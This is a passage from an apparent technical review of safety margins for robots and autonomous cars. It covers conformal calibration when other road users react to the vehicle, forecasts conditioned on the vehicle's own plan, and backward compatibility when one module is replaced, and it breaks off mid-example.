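Better perception reduces this drawback. Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with a network that predicts the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. Points predicted to be closer than a threshold count as occupied, and calibration sets the threshold in the same way as the inflation. In the rooms with rotated chairs, this version still had no collisions, and the researchers report a 46 percent improvement over the box version in how often it reached the goal. Fine-tuning the box detector on some of the calibration rooms also helped, but left fewer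 rooms for calibration. The inflation fell to 0.64 m with 200 rooms for each purpose, but rose to 0.93 m with 300 for tuning and 100 for calibration.

Simply trusting the detector's own confidence scores did not work. When the researchers enlarged boxes more where the detector was less confident, the robot reached the goal in 97 percent of rooms instead of 90 percent, but misdetections rose from 7 to 67 percent. (The 7 percent comes from a different set of simulated runs than the 0 percent above.)

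The "worst" viewpoint is only the worst of those sampled. Dixit and colleagues could not feasibly cover all possible states, so they use the same fixed set for calibration and for the planner's candidate positions. With 1,050, 1,500 and 2,000 samples, the inflation was 0.71, 0.69 and 0.75 m. It could not have dropped from 0.71 to 0.69 m if each larger set contained the smaller one, so the choice of states matters as well as the number. Fewer samples also left the planner with fewer possible routes, and with 1,050 the robot reached the goal in only 47 percent of rooms. The strict guarantee does not cover a planner that uses other positions or a camera that takes an image between two sampled states.

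The guarantee holds for 85 percent of rooms, which is low for a machine that could hurt someone. Under the stricter rule, a target of 99.9 percent would require at least 4,603 calibration rooms, and with exactly that many the bound would be the largest score among them. A household robot works in the same rooms every day, so if its home is among the 15 percent in which the bound fails, it may compute the same undersized box for a chair each time it passes.

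Calibrating separately for each region of the state space could avoid applying the worst error everywhere. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) does this for a predictor of other agents' paths. It bounds the effect of a policy change within each region using the region's diameter and an assumed limit on how quickly prediction errors vary with the state. Smaller regions tighten the bound but contain fewer calibration examples. The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of errors in a given state stays the same when the policy changes.

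### From single views to whole paths

When a robot builds a map over time, errors in the map depend on the order of its views as well as on its current position. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, therefore score each environment by the largest map error over all possible paths. Their robot has to keep 4 m away from people, 2 m from trucks and 0.5 m from trees. Their method gives each map cell a set of possible labels instead of enlarging boxes, and the planner uses the label that requires the largest distance. If a cell could contain either a tree or a person, the robot keeps 4 m away.

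The number of possible paths is infinite, so the researchers used 10 random paths in each of 50 simulated calibration environments. In 61 test environments, with a target of 90 percent, the label sets were correct throughout the trip in 90 percent of cases, and the robot completed its task safely in 97 percent. A planner that used only the most likely label did so in 66 percent, and it often failed because it mistook a person standing among trees for a tree.

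Sundarsingh and colleagues' test of the number of calibration paths comes closest to the control missing from the walking-robot experiments. Calibration with 1, 5, 10 and 20 paths per environment gave correct maps in 90, 88, 90 and 90 percent of cases, respectively. If the choice of path had caused a large shift, calibration with a single path should have done clearly worse. It probably did about as well because calibration and test trips both ran between random starting points and goals. Sundarsingh and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to their case.

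Calibrating on the worst path covers every path the planner might choose, but it does not protect against changes in the environment that the planner does not cause. Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the calibration and moved the robot to environments with one to ten randomly placed trees, at dusk or dawn instead of midday. The share of cases with correct maps fell from 90 to 80 percent, below the target, and the share completed safely fell from 97 to 93 percent. The trees had a larger effect than the light.

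All of these robots moved among stationary obstacles. The walking robot's map never changes free space back to occupied, so a person who steps into an area already marked as free would not appear on it. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) handles moving objects by calibrating the whole procedure, from the robot's observations to the predicted motion, with one score for each complete trajectory. Its guarantee requires calibration and test trajectories, including their observations, to be exchangeable. A planner that views the objects from new positions can break that condition even if the objects move exactly as before. People who react to the robot also change the motion it must predict.

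## Simulation experiments on safety margins when other road users react

A car driving past a pedestrian needs a forecast of the pedestrian's path and a safety margin for errors in that forecast. Conformal prediction can supply the margin from recorded errors, but pedestrians react to the car. The margin determines the car's plan, the plan changes how the pedestrian walks, and that changes the margin the car needs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

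Planning for other road users' worst reaction to any plan the car might choose would avoid the problem, as calibrating on the worst viewpoint did for the walking robot, but it tends to make the car overly cautious. Two 2025 studies instead adjust the margin in rounds, each time letting the car drive and measuring the errors.

### A margin that changes the walk it has to cover

Suppose pedestrians step further aside the closer a car passes. If the car keeps a margin of r meters around a pedestrian's predicted path, 90 percent of pedestrians stay within 1.2 − 0.25r meters of that path. With a margin of 2 m they hardly react, and 0.7 m would cover 90 percent of them. But if the engineers then set the margin to 0.7 m, the car passes closer, and covering 90 percent takes 1.025 m. The only performatively stable margin is 0.96 m, which covers exactly 90 percent of pedestrians when the car uses it.

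Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues approach such a margin from the safe side:

1. Start with a margin large enough to be safe, and compute a plan for it.
2. Run the plan many times. In each run, record the pedestrian's largest distance from the predicted path.
3. Compute the conformal bound q from these distances. It is valid for the plan that has just run.
4. Add the most by which switching to the next plan could increase the pedestrian's deviation. The sum is the next margin.
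5. Compute and run the plan for the new margin, and return to step 2.

Step 4 applies a technique called adversarially robust conformal prediction, which raises a bound by the largest effect that any allowed disturbance could have on the scores. Here the disturbance is the change of plan. The difficulty is that the next plan depends on the next margin, which is still unknown. The researchers therefore assume two limits on sensitivity. One meter of change in the margin changes the plan by at most L, and one unit of change in the plan moves the pedestrian by at most β. Their product κ = β·L limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per meter of change in the margin. The next margin r′ must then satisfy

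r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r

The table shows this rule applied to the example with κ = 0.5, which is cautious because the true response is 0.25 m per meter. The naive rule uses the latest q as the next margin.

| Episode | Naive margin | Margin needed | Margin with κ = 0.5 | Margin needed |
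|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 m | 0.700 m | 2.000 m | 0.700 m |
| 1 | 0.700 m | 1.025 m | 1.133 m | 0.917 m |
| 2 | 1.025 m | 0.944 m | 0.989 m | 0.953 m |
| 3 | 0.944 m | 0.964 m | 0.965 m | 0.959 m |

The naive margin is too small in episodes 1 and 3, while the margin with the extra term is always sufficient. The extra term vanishes when the margin stops changing, so both rules settle at 0.96 m. The term helps only in the episodes before that.

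### A car, a pedestrian and six drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car driving past one pedestrian for 5 seconds. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and also moved away from the car, at 0.5 m/s when the car was 1 m away and at 0.1 m/s when it was 3 m away. They deliberately gave the car a forecast that ignored this reaction. The car had to stay at least 0.8 m plus the margin away from the predicted position at every moment. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin of the predicted position for the whole run in 90 percent of cases. To obtain 95 percent confidence in each bound, they used the 939th-smallest of the 1,000 distances instead of the 901st.

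With the extra term, the margin shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 m and met the target throughout. Under the naive rule, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered once the margin stabilized. Two other methods kept an outdated calibration result. Their margins stayed near 0.54 m, and they lost almost all coverage.

A shortfall of 0.24 m can matter this much because the random part of the simulated walk is small, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 m in each direction after 5 seconds. Nearly all pedestrians therefore step aside by similar amounts, so a margin that is too small for one is too small for most. However, the simulated pedestrian only moves away from the car, so a pedestrian who leaves the margin is usually further from danger than predicted. The simulation omits the more dangerous reaction, in which a pedestrian steps into the road because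 the car has slowed down.

The other test had one drone flying among five others, with 200 runs per episode and κ set to 0.6. The starting margin was 8 m and the first measured bound 1.31 m, so the rule gives

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6) = 6.11/1.6 = 3.82 m

This matches the reported margin for the next episode. By episode 5 the margin had shrunk to about 1.02 m. The rule could not have set a margin below 1.31 m if the measured bound had stayed at that value, so the other drones must have kept closer to their predicted paths as the margin shrank. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

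The researchers prove that the margin converges if κ is below 1/3, a condition the drone study does not meet. The limit comes from the case in which the margin has to grow. If the margin is too small by some amount, the next one can overshoot by up to 2κ/(1 − κ) times that amount, which is a factor of 3 at κ = 0.6. When the margin has to shrink, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, so the error decreases. The drones' margin started far too large and shrank, which explains why it could settle anyway. With exact measurements, the rule would never move a margin from above its resting point to below it, so only sampling error could make the drones' margin too small. The safety guarantee for each episode does not require convergence, only that κ is a true upper limit.

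In the drone study, κ was probably much larger than the actual response. The measured bound fell by roughly 0.3 m while the margin fell by about 7 m, or about 0.04 m per meter. This is an average over the whole range, but κ has to cover the most sensitive flight at the most sensitive margin.

None of the methods in the drone study caused a collision, including those without the extra term, so the absence of collisions provides no evidence for that term. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to fly in a group where every drone avoided collisions, so they kept clear of the test drone and were little affected by its changes of plan. The study also counted a collision only when two drones came within 11.5 cm of each other, while even the outdated margin was 1.31 m.

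The drone study also weakens its guarantee by calculating a separate bound for each of the five other drones and using the largest. This guarantees at least 90 percent coverage for each drone, but only 50 percent for all five at once. Scoring each run by its worst drone would have avoided this. Measured coverage still stayed above 90 percent.

### The same rule for errors in the vehicle's own model

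A margin can also change the errors it covers when no other road user is present. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply the rule to a controller that relies on an imperfect model of its own machine. In their example, a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe. The system's position must stay above zero. In the model, positive commands increase the position, but in reality they decrease it. A controller that always sends −0.3 is therefore safe by accident. Calibration on its runs gives a margin of about 1.34 for the model's error. With that margin, the safety filter tries to keep the position further from zero by sending positive commands, and every run crosses zero within 2 seconds.

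In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, κ was set to 0.3, which meets the convergence condition, and the margin settled within about two episodes. It covered the model's errors in 99.8 percent of runs, compared with 87.2 percent for naive recalibration and 66.8 percent for a single calibration, against a target of 90 percent. All three methods again avoided every collision, so here too they differed in the validity of the bound but not in safety. The 99.8 percent coverage also suggests that the rule was more cautious than the target required.

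### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit do not use the extra term. They describe one round of calibration and driving as a map from one traffic distribution to the next. At a fixed point of the map, which corresponds to performative stability, the distribution stops changing and the margin is valid.

The margin updates provably converge to a single fixed point if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One limits how much the margin changes when the traffic changes, and the other limits how much the traffic changes when the margin changes. In the pedestrian example, the response of 0.25 m per meter meets this condition. To prevent large swings, each update moves the margin only part of the way to its new value, by 80 or 90 percent in the main tests.

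Engineers can run this procedure without knowing the sensitivities, which is a considerable advantage over a rule that requires κ, but the guarantee applies only at the fixed point. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a margin that is too large, while Binny and Dixit start with none. In Binny and Dixit's two-car simulation, 42.5 percent of the runs without a margin ended in a collision.

The simulated cars start on a circle and head roughly for the opposite side. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. Only the ego vehicle uses a safety margin in the two-car runs, while all the cars use one in the three-car runs. In the table, a miss is a forecast for which the car's actual position lay outside the margin.

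| Method | Success, two cars | Misses, two cars (limit 15%) | Success, three cars | Misses, three cars (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | not applicable | 24.5% | not applicable |
| Calibrated once | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Recalibrated | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

Calibrating the safety margin only once made it much too large with two cars and much too small with three. With two cars, the ego vehicle deviated widely from its path and sometimes deadlocked with the other car. The margin was probably too large because the calibration runs, which used no margins, included close encounters and sudden evasive moves that disappeared once the ego vehicle kept its distance. With three cars, every car drove differently after calibration, so the recorded errors no longer applied to any of them.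 The engineers could not have known in advance whether the margin would be too large or too small.

The paper's headline gain of up to 9.6 percent is relative. With three cars, the success rate rose from 88.5 to 97.0 percent, or 8.5 percentage points, with the version that also retrains the predictor in every round. In the same test, recalibration alone succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, no better than a single calibration, although it reduced misses from 40.4 to 11.0 percent.

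The three-car test also shows that meeting a stopping rule does not prove convergence. Recalibration alone met the rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to swing again, and more widely when they smoothed less. They conclude that the fixed point of recalibration alone is unstable. The second round was better than the fourth, with a success rate of 89.5 percent and misses just under the 10 percent limit.

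Performance could be poor before the fixed point was reached. With three cars and a retrained predictor, the margins missed 71 percent of forecasts in the first round and 27 percent in the second. Each round consisted of at least 250 runs. In a simulator these rounds take only computing time, but on public roads they would expose people to margins known to be too small. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) also alternates between calibration and planning, and simulates the crowd between rounds of planning. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that its guarantee also holds only after convergence, which is not certain to happen.

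### Where the first margin comes from

The rule with κ protects every episode only if the first margin is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing a first margin large enough for any plan the car is allowed to follow. This is easy for a drone in open air, but a margin of 8 m around every pedestrian would close most city streets to a car. If the only plan that satisfies the margin is to stand still, the first recordings show only how people walk past a stationary car, and the first step towards driving then relies almost entirely on κ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead accounts for the shift by reweighting the calibration data, but it also assumes an initial safe policy.

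The value of κ is harder to obtain. The formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive for β adds up the largest possible effects step by step, so β grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. For their simulated pedestrian, β is roughly 190 if the car never comes closer than 0.8 m. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 m/s could then move the pedestrian by 19 m within 5 seconds. But in the simulation, a pedestrian at that distance moves away from the car at no more than 0.6 m/s, or about 3 m in 5 seconds.

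The researchers therefore propose estimating the sensitivities from data, by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change observed. They lower the stated confidence to account for the chance that the estimate is too low. But the range has to include small margins, which may be unsafe to drive with. Testing them in a simulator is harmless, though the resulting κ is only as accurate as the simulated people's behavior.

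Engineers are in a better position when they have designed all the machines involved, because they know the control laws and the limits on the errors and can therefore calculate κ. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of cooperating robots. In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together, and the margins cover errors in the lifting force. The calculated κ is 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones, and no pair of simulated missions exceeded these values. With a target of 90 percent, the final margins covered the light drones' errors in 99.9 percent of missions and the heavy drones' errors in 96.1 percent. The margin fell from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons for the light drones, but only to 1.48 newtons for the heavy ones. If no new margin satisfies the rule, the team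 returns to its first, safe one.

No such formula exists for a pedestrian. As with retraining, no finite κ limits the response if people switch abruptly between waiting and crossing. The simulated pedestrian never switches like this, because it moves away at a speed that changes smoothly with distance. The simulated drones and cars in both 2025 studies also avoid collisions themselves, so the results provide little evidence about road users who are distracted or who test how far the car will give way.

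### One encounter, many times over

The guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also does not cover a whole drive through a city. The forecast stays the same in every episode, and in the pedestrian study the car follows a plan it fixes before the encounter. The 1,000 runs per episode therefore repeat a single situation, and 20 episodes require 20,000 runs. Each update also has a 5 percent chance of resting on unrepresentative runs. If these failures are independent, the guaranteed chance that all of 20 updates are valid is about 36 percent. Engineers can set a stricter level for each update, but this requires more runs or a larger margin.

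When a shift has an observable outside cause, it may not be necessary to repeat the encounter in every new condition. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a generative model on traffic under different conditions, such as different traffic densities. At run time, the vehicle measures the current condition, generates synthetic trajectories for it, and calibrates its margin on those, with an allowance for the model's errors. In simulation, this kept the vehicle safe under several shifts, while a margin calibrated on a fixed dataset led to more safety violations. However, the vehicle cannot tell from traffic density how people will respond to a new plan. To predict their responses, the model would need to take the plan as an input and be trained on recordings of people reacting to similar plans.

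## Prediction experiments that condition on the vehicle's own plan

If a forecast ignores the car's plan, a safety margin has to cover its errors. Engineers can instead give the forecaster the plan as an input, so that it predicts how other road users would react to each plan the car is considering.

### How a forecast absorbs the driving in its logs

A forecaster trained on logs learns what other road users did next in scenes like the current one, including how they reacted to what the recorded car did. At a merge where human drivers usually waited, the cars on the main road usually kept their speed, so the forecaster predicts they will keep it. A planner that relies on this forecast will wait too, even where the other drivers would have made room. Robotics researchers call the extreme case the frozen robot problem, in which the forecast paths block every way forward and the robot stops.

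*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, reports that benchmarks typically score forecasts made without the ego vehicle's plan. Ego-conditioned predictors, which take the plan as an input, are usually given the path that the recorded car went on to take during training, but in use they receive candidate paths from the planner.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, built a planner around such a forecaster. At each planning step, it works as follows:

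1. Generate paths along the current lane and its neighbors, each at five target speeds, and keep five clearly different ones, called anchors. Each covers 4 seconds.
2. For each anchor, run the forecaster forward in half-second steps. The forecaster, SMART, treats motion as a sequence of short path segments and predicts each road user's next segment from everyone's earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.
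3. After every step, overwrite the segment predicted for the ego vehicle with the anchor's segment. The other road users' next segments then respond to the anchor.
4. Refine each anchor against its own forecast. Try 24 variations of steering and acceleration, keep the best six, sample new variations around them, and repeat this ten times. The score rewards progress, comfort and safety, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
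5. Choose the refined plan with the highest score.

The penalty is needed because the forecast predicts how other drivers react to the anchor, not to the refined plan. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that other drivers react to the type of maneuver and hardly notice its details.

### Seeing a driver go and making a car go

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recorded merges, half of the other drivers would yield if the recorded car went first. The recorded car's human driver sees cues that the forecaster does not receive, such as a glance, and goes first in 90 percent of the merges where the other driver would yield and 10 percent of the rest.

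| | Other driver would yield | Other driver would not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Human goes | 450 | 50 |
| Human waits | 50 | 450 |

The other driver gives way in 450 of the 1,000 merges, so a forecaster that isn't given the car's plan predicts a 45 percent chance of yielding whatever the car intends to do. An ego-conditioned forecaster learns that 450 of the 500 drivers yielded after the car chose "go", so it predicts 90 percent for that plan. But if a planner chose "go" regardless of the cues, it would meet all 1,000 drivers, and only 50 percent of them would yield.

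Suppose the planner scores 1 point for going first if the other driver yields, loses 5 points if the other driver doesn't, and scores 0 for waiting. With a predicted 90 percent chance that the other driver yields, going first appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points on average, so the planner goes first at every merge. Other drivers actually yield only half the time, so its true average is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 points. The planner has 500 conflicts in 1,000 merges, compared with 50 for the human driver.

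Statisticians distinguish the observational probability of yielding, given that a car was seen to go, from the interventional probability, given that something made it go. The planner needs the second, but training on logs estimates the first. Testing on logs also favors the wrong forecast, as the average squared errors show:

| Test data | Forecast of 90 percent | Forecast of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
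| Logged merges where the human went | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Merges where the planner always goes | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Planners that imitate human drivers can inherit a similar bias. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that context such as weather or traffic density affects both the recorded scene and the recorded plan, so a planner can learn associations that are not causal.

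### From conditional to interventional forecasts

*PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) presented an early ego-conditioned model. It forecasts all the cars in a scene together, step by step, and each car reacts to where the others were one step earlier. Random numbers represent the drivers' unknown decisions. To predict the reactions to a plan, the researchers fix the ego vehicle's numbers and sample the others. Giving the model the ego vehicle's goal improved the forecasts for all the cars, but no vehicle carried out the plans.

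*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021), a study mainly from Waymo, replaced the step-by-step simulation with a network that takes in a whole plan and outputs whole trajectories. The network was trained on 19 million driving scenarios. In 95 percent of the training samples, it received the actual future path of one randomly chosen car, and in the rest it received none, so it can forecast with or without a known path. Knowing the path reduced the average error over 15 seconds by 10 percent, from 3.49 to 3.14 m. On the public Argoverse dataset, the gain was only 0.8 percent on a different error measure.

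Tolstaya and colleagues also describe two cars that brake side by side because a traffic light has changed. Given that one car brakes, the model predicts that the other will too. A planner using this forecast could act as if its own braking would make the neighboring car stop. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlation from causation.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, added a conditional forecaster to a planner. The planner generates 10 to 30 candidate paths, forecasts how other road users would react to each, and ranks the paths with a scoring function learned from human driving. Conditioning improved both the forecasts and the plans. However, they judged plans by closeness to the human's recorded path, and a planner can match that path even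 if its forecasts for the other candidates are wrong.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) identified a further problem with supplying the whole plan at once: the forecaster can use the end of the plan to infer earlier events. In one simulation, a robot car and a human-driven car were both 15 m from a crossing point, the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. The robot then accelerated hard to 10 m/s. In the simulated traffic, a driver in the robot's position would normally do this only if the other car was giving way, so the acceleration counts as evidence that the human yielded. The observational forecast was that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated runs, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise often braked much later than forecast.

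Tang and colleagues looked for the same leak in Trajectron++, an established forecaster, using real driving data. They split the 6-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. About 40 percent of the improvement in the predicted position came from the later two parts, which the other drivers could not yet have seen. When the researchers blocked the channel responsible, this share fell to zero. The model's average position error stayed at 1.61 m, but its likelihood score, where lower is better, rose from 1.61 to 1.77, so a benchmark using that score would have ranked the leaking model higher.

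Later forecasting models are designed to prevent the leak. *MotionLM* (2023) restricts each prediction step to information from earlier steps. The overwriting in INTERACT also prevents the leak. Its developers call this exact conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because the car follows the anchor regardless of what the others do.

Blocking the leak still doesn't correct the merging example. Once the car starts to go, a forecaster that uses only the past has that motion in its input, and in its logs 90 percent of drivers yielded after a car started to go. The forecaster no longer uses information about the future that it shouldn't have, but its predictions are still influenced by cues that only the human saw.

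### Does conditioning improve driving?

In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) forecast how surrounding cars react to the ego vehicle's plan by simulating each car with a learned driver model. The ego vehicle follows the given plan, and the other cars respond to the current scene every 0.2 seconds. They trained the driver model in two ways on part of a dataset of 36,279 recorded vehicles. With behavior cloning, 10.6 percent of the simulated cars collided within 10 seconds. With training in simulation, where the model could learn from its own mistakes, the collision rate was 0.65 percent. The position errors were much closer, at 14.4 m and 13.6 m, so comparing them alone would have missed most of the difference.

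The researchers then changed one car's plan at an all-way stop. In the recording, that car turned first while an oncoming car waited. When they made it brake for 5 seconds instead, the model predicted that the oncoming car would cross first and that the car behind the oncoming car would also set off earlier. This prediction is plausible, but it can't be checked against the recording, which shows only what happened when the first car turned. The researchers set the plans by hand and did not test a planner.

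Distelzweig and colleagues tested planning directly by changing only the forecasts in INTERACT. They used nuPlan, a simulator built on real driving logs, in which a simple car-following rule controls the other cars. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Forecast | Difficult everyday scenes | 30 lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the anchor | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Same forecaster, unconditioned | 85.5 | 84.7 |
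| Every road user keeps its velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Conditioning the forecast on the vehicle's own plan made no difference in the everyday scenes and added 4.4 points in the lane changes. No version caused a collision in the lane changes, so the gain came from progress along the route rather than from safety. The unconditioned learned forecast did slightly worse in the lane changes than assuming constant velocity. With only 30 scenes, differences of this size are uncertain.

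The car-following rule may also inflate the conditioned planner's results, because assuming that others will yield rarely has bad consequences when simulated cars always brake for a vehicle ahead. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) varied how cooperative the other drivers were and compared five planners that used the same forecaster and optimizer, with 20 simulated runs per scenario.

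| Forecast used by the planner | Adjacent-lane merges completed | On-ramp collisions | Average on-ramp time | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 37.5% | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |
| Conditioned on the previous plan only | 56.3% | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
| Conditioned, most likely reaction only | 62.5% | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
| Conditioned, several reactions with fixed probabilities | 56.3% | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |
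| Conditioned, several reactions with updated probabilities | 75% | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |

The three simpler conditioned planners merged from the on-ramp faster than the unconditioned one, but they collided in 12 of 60 runs, while the unconditioned one collided in 2 of 20. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the collisions to forecasts that overestimated how often others would yield. The difference in collision rates could be due to chance. A planner with a true collision rate of 14 percent would complete 20 runs without a collision about 5 percent of the time. The reported merge rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which is impossible with 20 runs, so the merge-rate column must be missing some runs.

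The full method samples several possible reactions to each group of similar plans and updates their probabilities as the forecast proceeds. Uncertainty about the other driver raises the estimated collision risk, so the planner tends to choose actions that reveal the driver's intention early, such as edging forward.

The merging example shows why this can help even with an overconfident forecaster. Suppose the car edges forward, and 90 percent of the drivers who would yield slow down within a second, compared with 10 percent of the others. If the other car doesn't slow down in that time, the true chance that it will yield is 10 percent. A forecaster that started at 90 percent would drop to 50 percent, which is still far too high but below the 83 percent needed to justify going first. The planner would then wait, as long as it had left enough room to stop.

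### Replacing the forecast with the truth

If better forecasts of reactions improve driving, perfect ones should help most. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this in nuPlan by giving existing planners learned forecasts, perfect forecasts or none. In reactive traffic, a perfect forecast is what the simulated cars would do in response to the ego vehicle. Pedestrians follow their recorded paths. The table gives closed-loop scores on 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes and on 80 difficult scenes from the interPlan benchmark, including jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic.

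| Planner | Ordinary: learned | Ordinary: perfect | Ordinary: none | Difficult: learned | Difficult: perfect | Difficult: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

Removing the forecasts lowered nearly every score, but perfect forecasts raised no score by more than 1.4 points and lowered all four planners' scores in the difficult scenes. DTPP, the only one of the four that forecasts a separate reaction to each candidate plan, lost 12 points in those scenes. Its collision and time-to-collision scores still improved, so perfect forecasts made it safer but made its driving worse in other respects.

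Distelzweig and colleagues considered whether unrealistic simulated traffic caused these results. They rejected this explanation because perfect forecasts also failed to help the learned planners when the other cars replayed their recordings. In that setting, DTPP's score fell from 64.5 to 53.7. A mismatch inside the planner could still explain the results. DTPP ranks plans with a learned cost function, and if that function has adapted to the errors of its own forecaster, perfect forecasts are unfamiliar inputs. This would be another case of improving one module and making another perform worse, but the study did not retrain the cost functions to check. The "none" condition may also give the planner unfamiliar inputs, because it sets all future positions to zero.

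The choice of candidate plans mattered more than the forecasts. A forecast of how others would react to a lane change is useful only if the planner considers changing lanes. A rule-based planner that considered 15 candidates, nearly all in its own lane, scored 42.0 in the difficult scenes. Adding lane-change candidates, for 60 in total, raised the score to 63.7, while adding more candidates in the same lane barely helped.

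Learned planners respond to their forecasts, but not always. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered the internal forecasts of three driving models, for example by moving another car's predicted path into the ego vehicle's way. The plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases. Some plans also stayed close to the recorded path despite imprecise forecasts.

### Reactions to maneuvers that no human made

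A forecaster can learn from driving logs how other drivers would react to a plan if its inputs include every cue that influenced both the human driver's choice and the other drivers' reactions. The logs must also include cases where humans made the same maneuver in the same kind of scene.

Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet. Suppose the cue in the merging example is a slight slowing of the other car, and engineers add it to the forecaster's inputs. If the human goes exactly when the cue appears, the forecaster correctly learns that 90 percent of drivers yield in those cases. Only 10 percent would yield without the cue, but the logs contain no example of a human going without it. The forecaster will still predict a chance of yielding for that case, quite possibly close to 90 percent, because the other driver yielded almost every time the human went in its training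 data. More logs from the same careful drivers would not correct the error.

Researchers have mostly responded by keeping plans close to what human drivers did. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest first checking how likely a human would be to drive the candidate plan. Tang and colleagues recommend a detector for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner cannot exploit the forecaster's errors. PRECOG's planning objective weighs reaching the goal against the probability of the whole scene under human driving.

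INTERACT penalizes plans for leaving the anchor. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed this penalty, progress in the everyday scenes rose by 4 points, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 in the lane changes. The optimizer had found plans that looked good only because the forecast still described reactions to a different plan. The penalty only keeps the plan near its anchor, so if no human would have driven the anchor itself, the forecast is still an extrapolation.

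Engineers can simulate traffic without the ego vehicle, which logs recorded from that vehicle cannot show because it is always present. Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, trained one forecaster on such simulated traffic and compared its forecasts with those for traffic that included the ego vehicle. The difference is an estimate of the ego vehicle's influence on each road user. However, the simulated drivers react according to rules that the researchers wrote.

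A deployed autonomous car's logs can provide better evidence than a human driver's, because engineers can record every input to the car's decisions. If the forecaster receives the same inputs, no hidden cue can explain why the car went in some cases and waited in others. Engineers could also vary the car's behavior at random, for instance by having it edge forward slightly earlier or later when both are safe, to see how others react to each choice. Random steering corrections similarly reveal the effect of steering on the lane car. Engineers can responsibly make only mild variations, so predictions of how others react to bold maneuvers would remain extrapolations.

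## Experiments that replace or retrain one module

Engineers make many updates to a single module while leaving the rest of the system unchanged, such as giving a forecaster the car's plan as an input. They usually approve an update because it improves the average score, but the average doesn't show which cases changed. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips can disrupt the software that uses a model's output even when average accuracy rises. The fewer negative flips an update causes, the more backward compatible it is.

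### Forty frames that the planner does not expect

Suppose an old detector is right on 900 of 1,000 test frames, and a new one is right on 930 because it corrects 70 of the old detector's errors but makes 40 new ones.

| | New detector right | New detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 860 | 40 |
| Old detector wrong | 70 | 30 |

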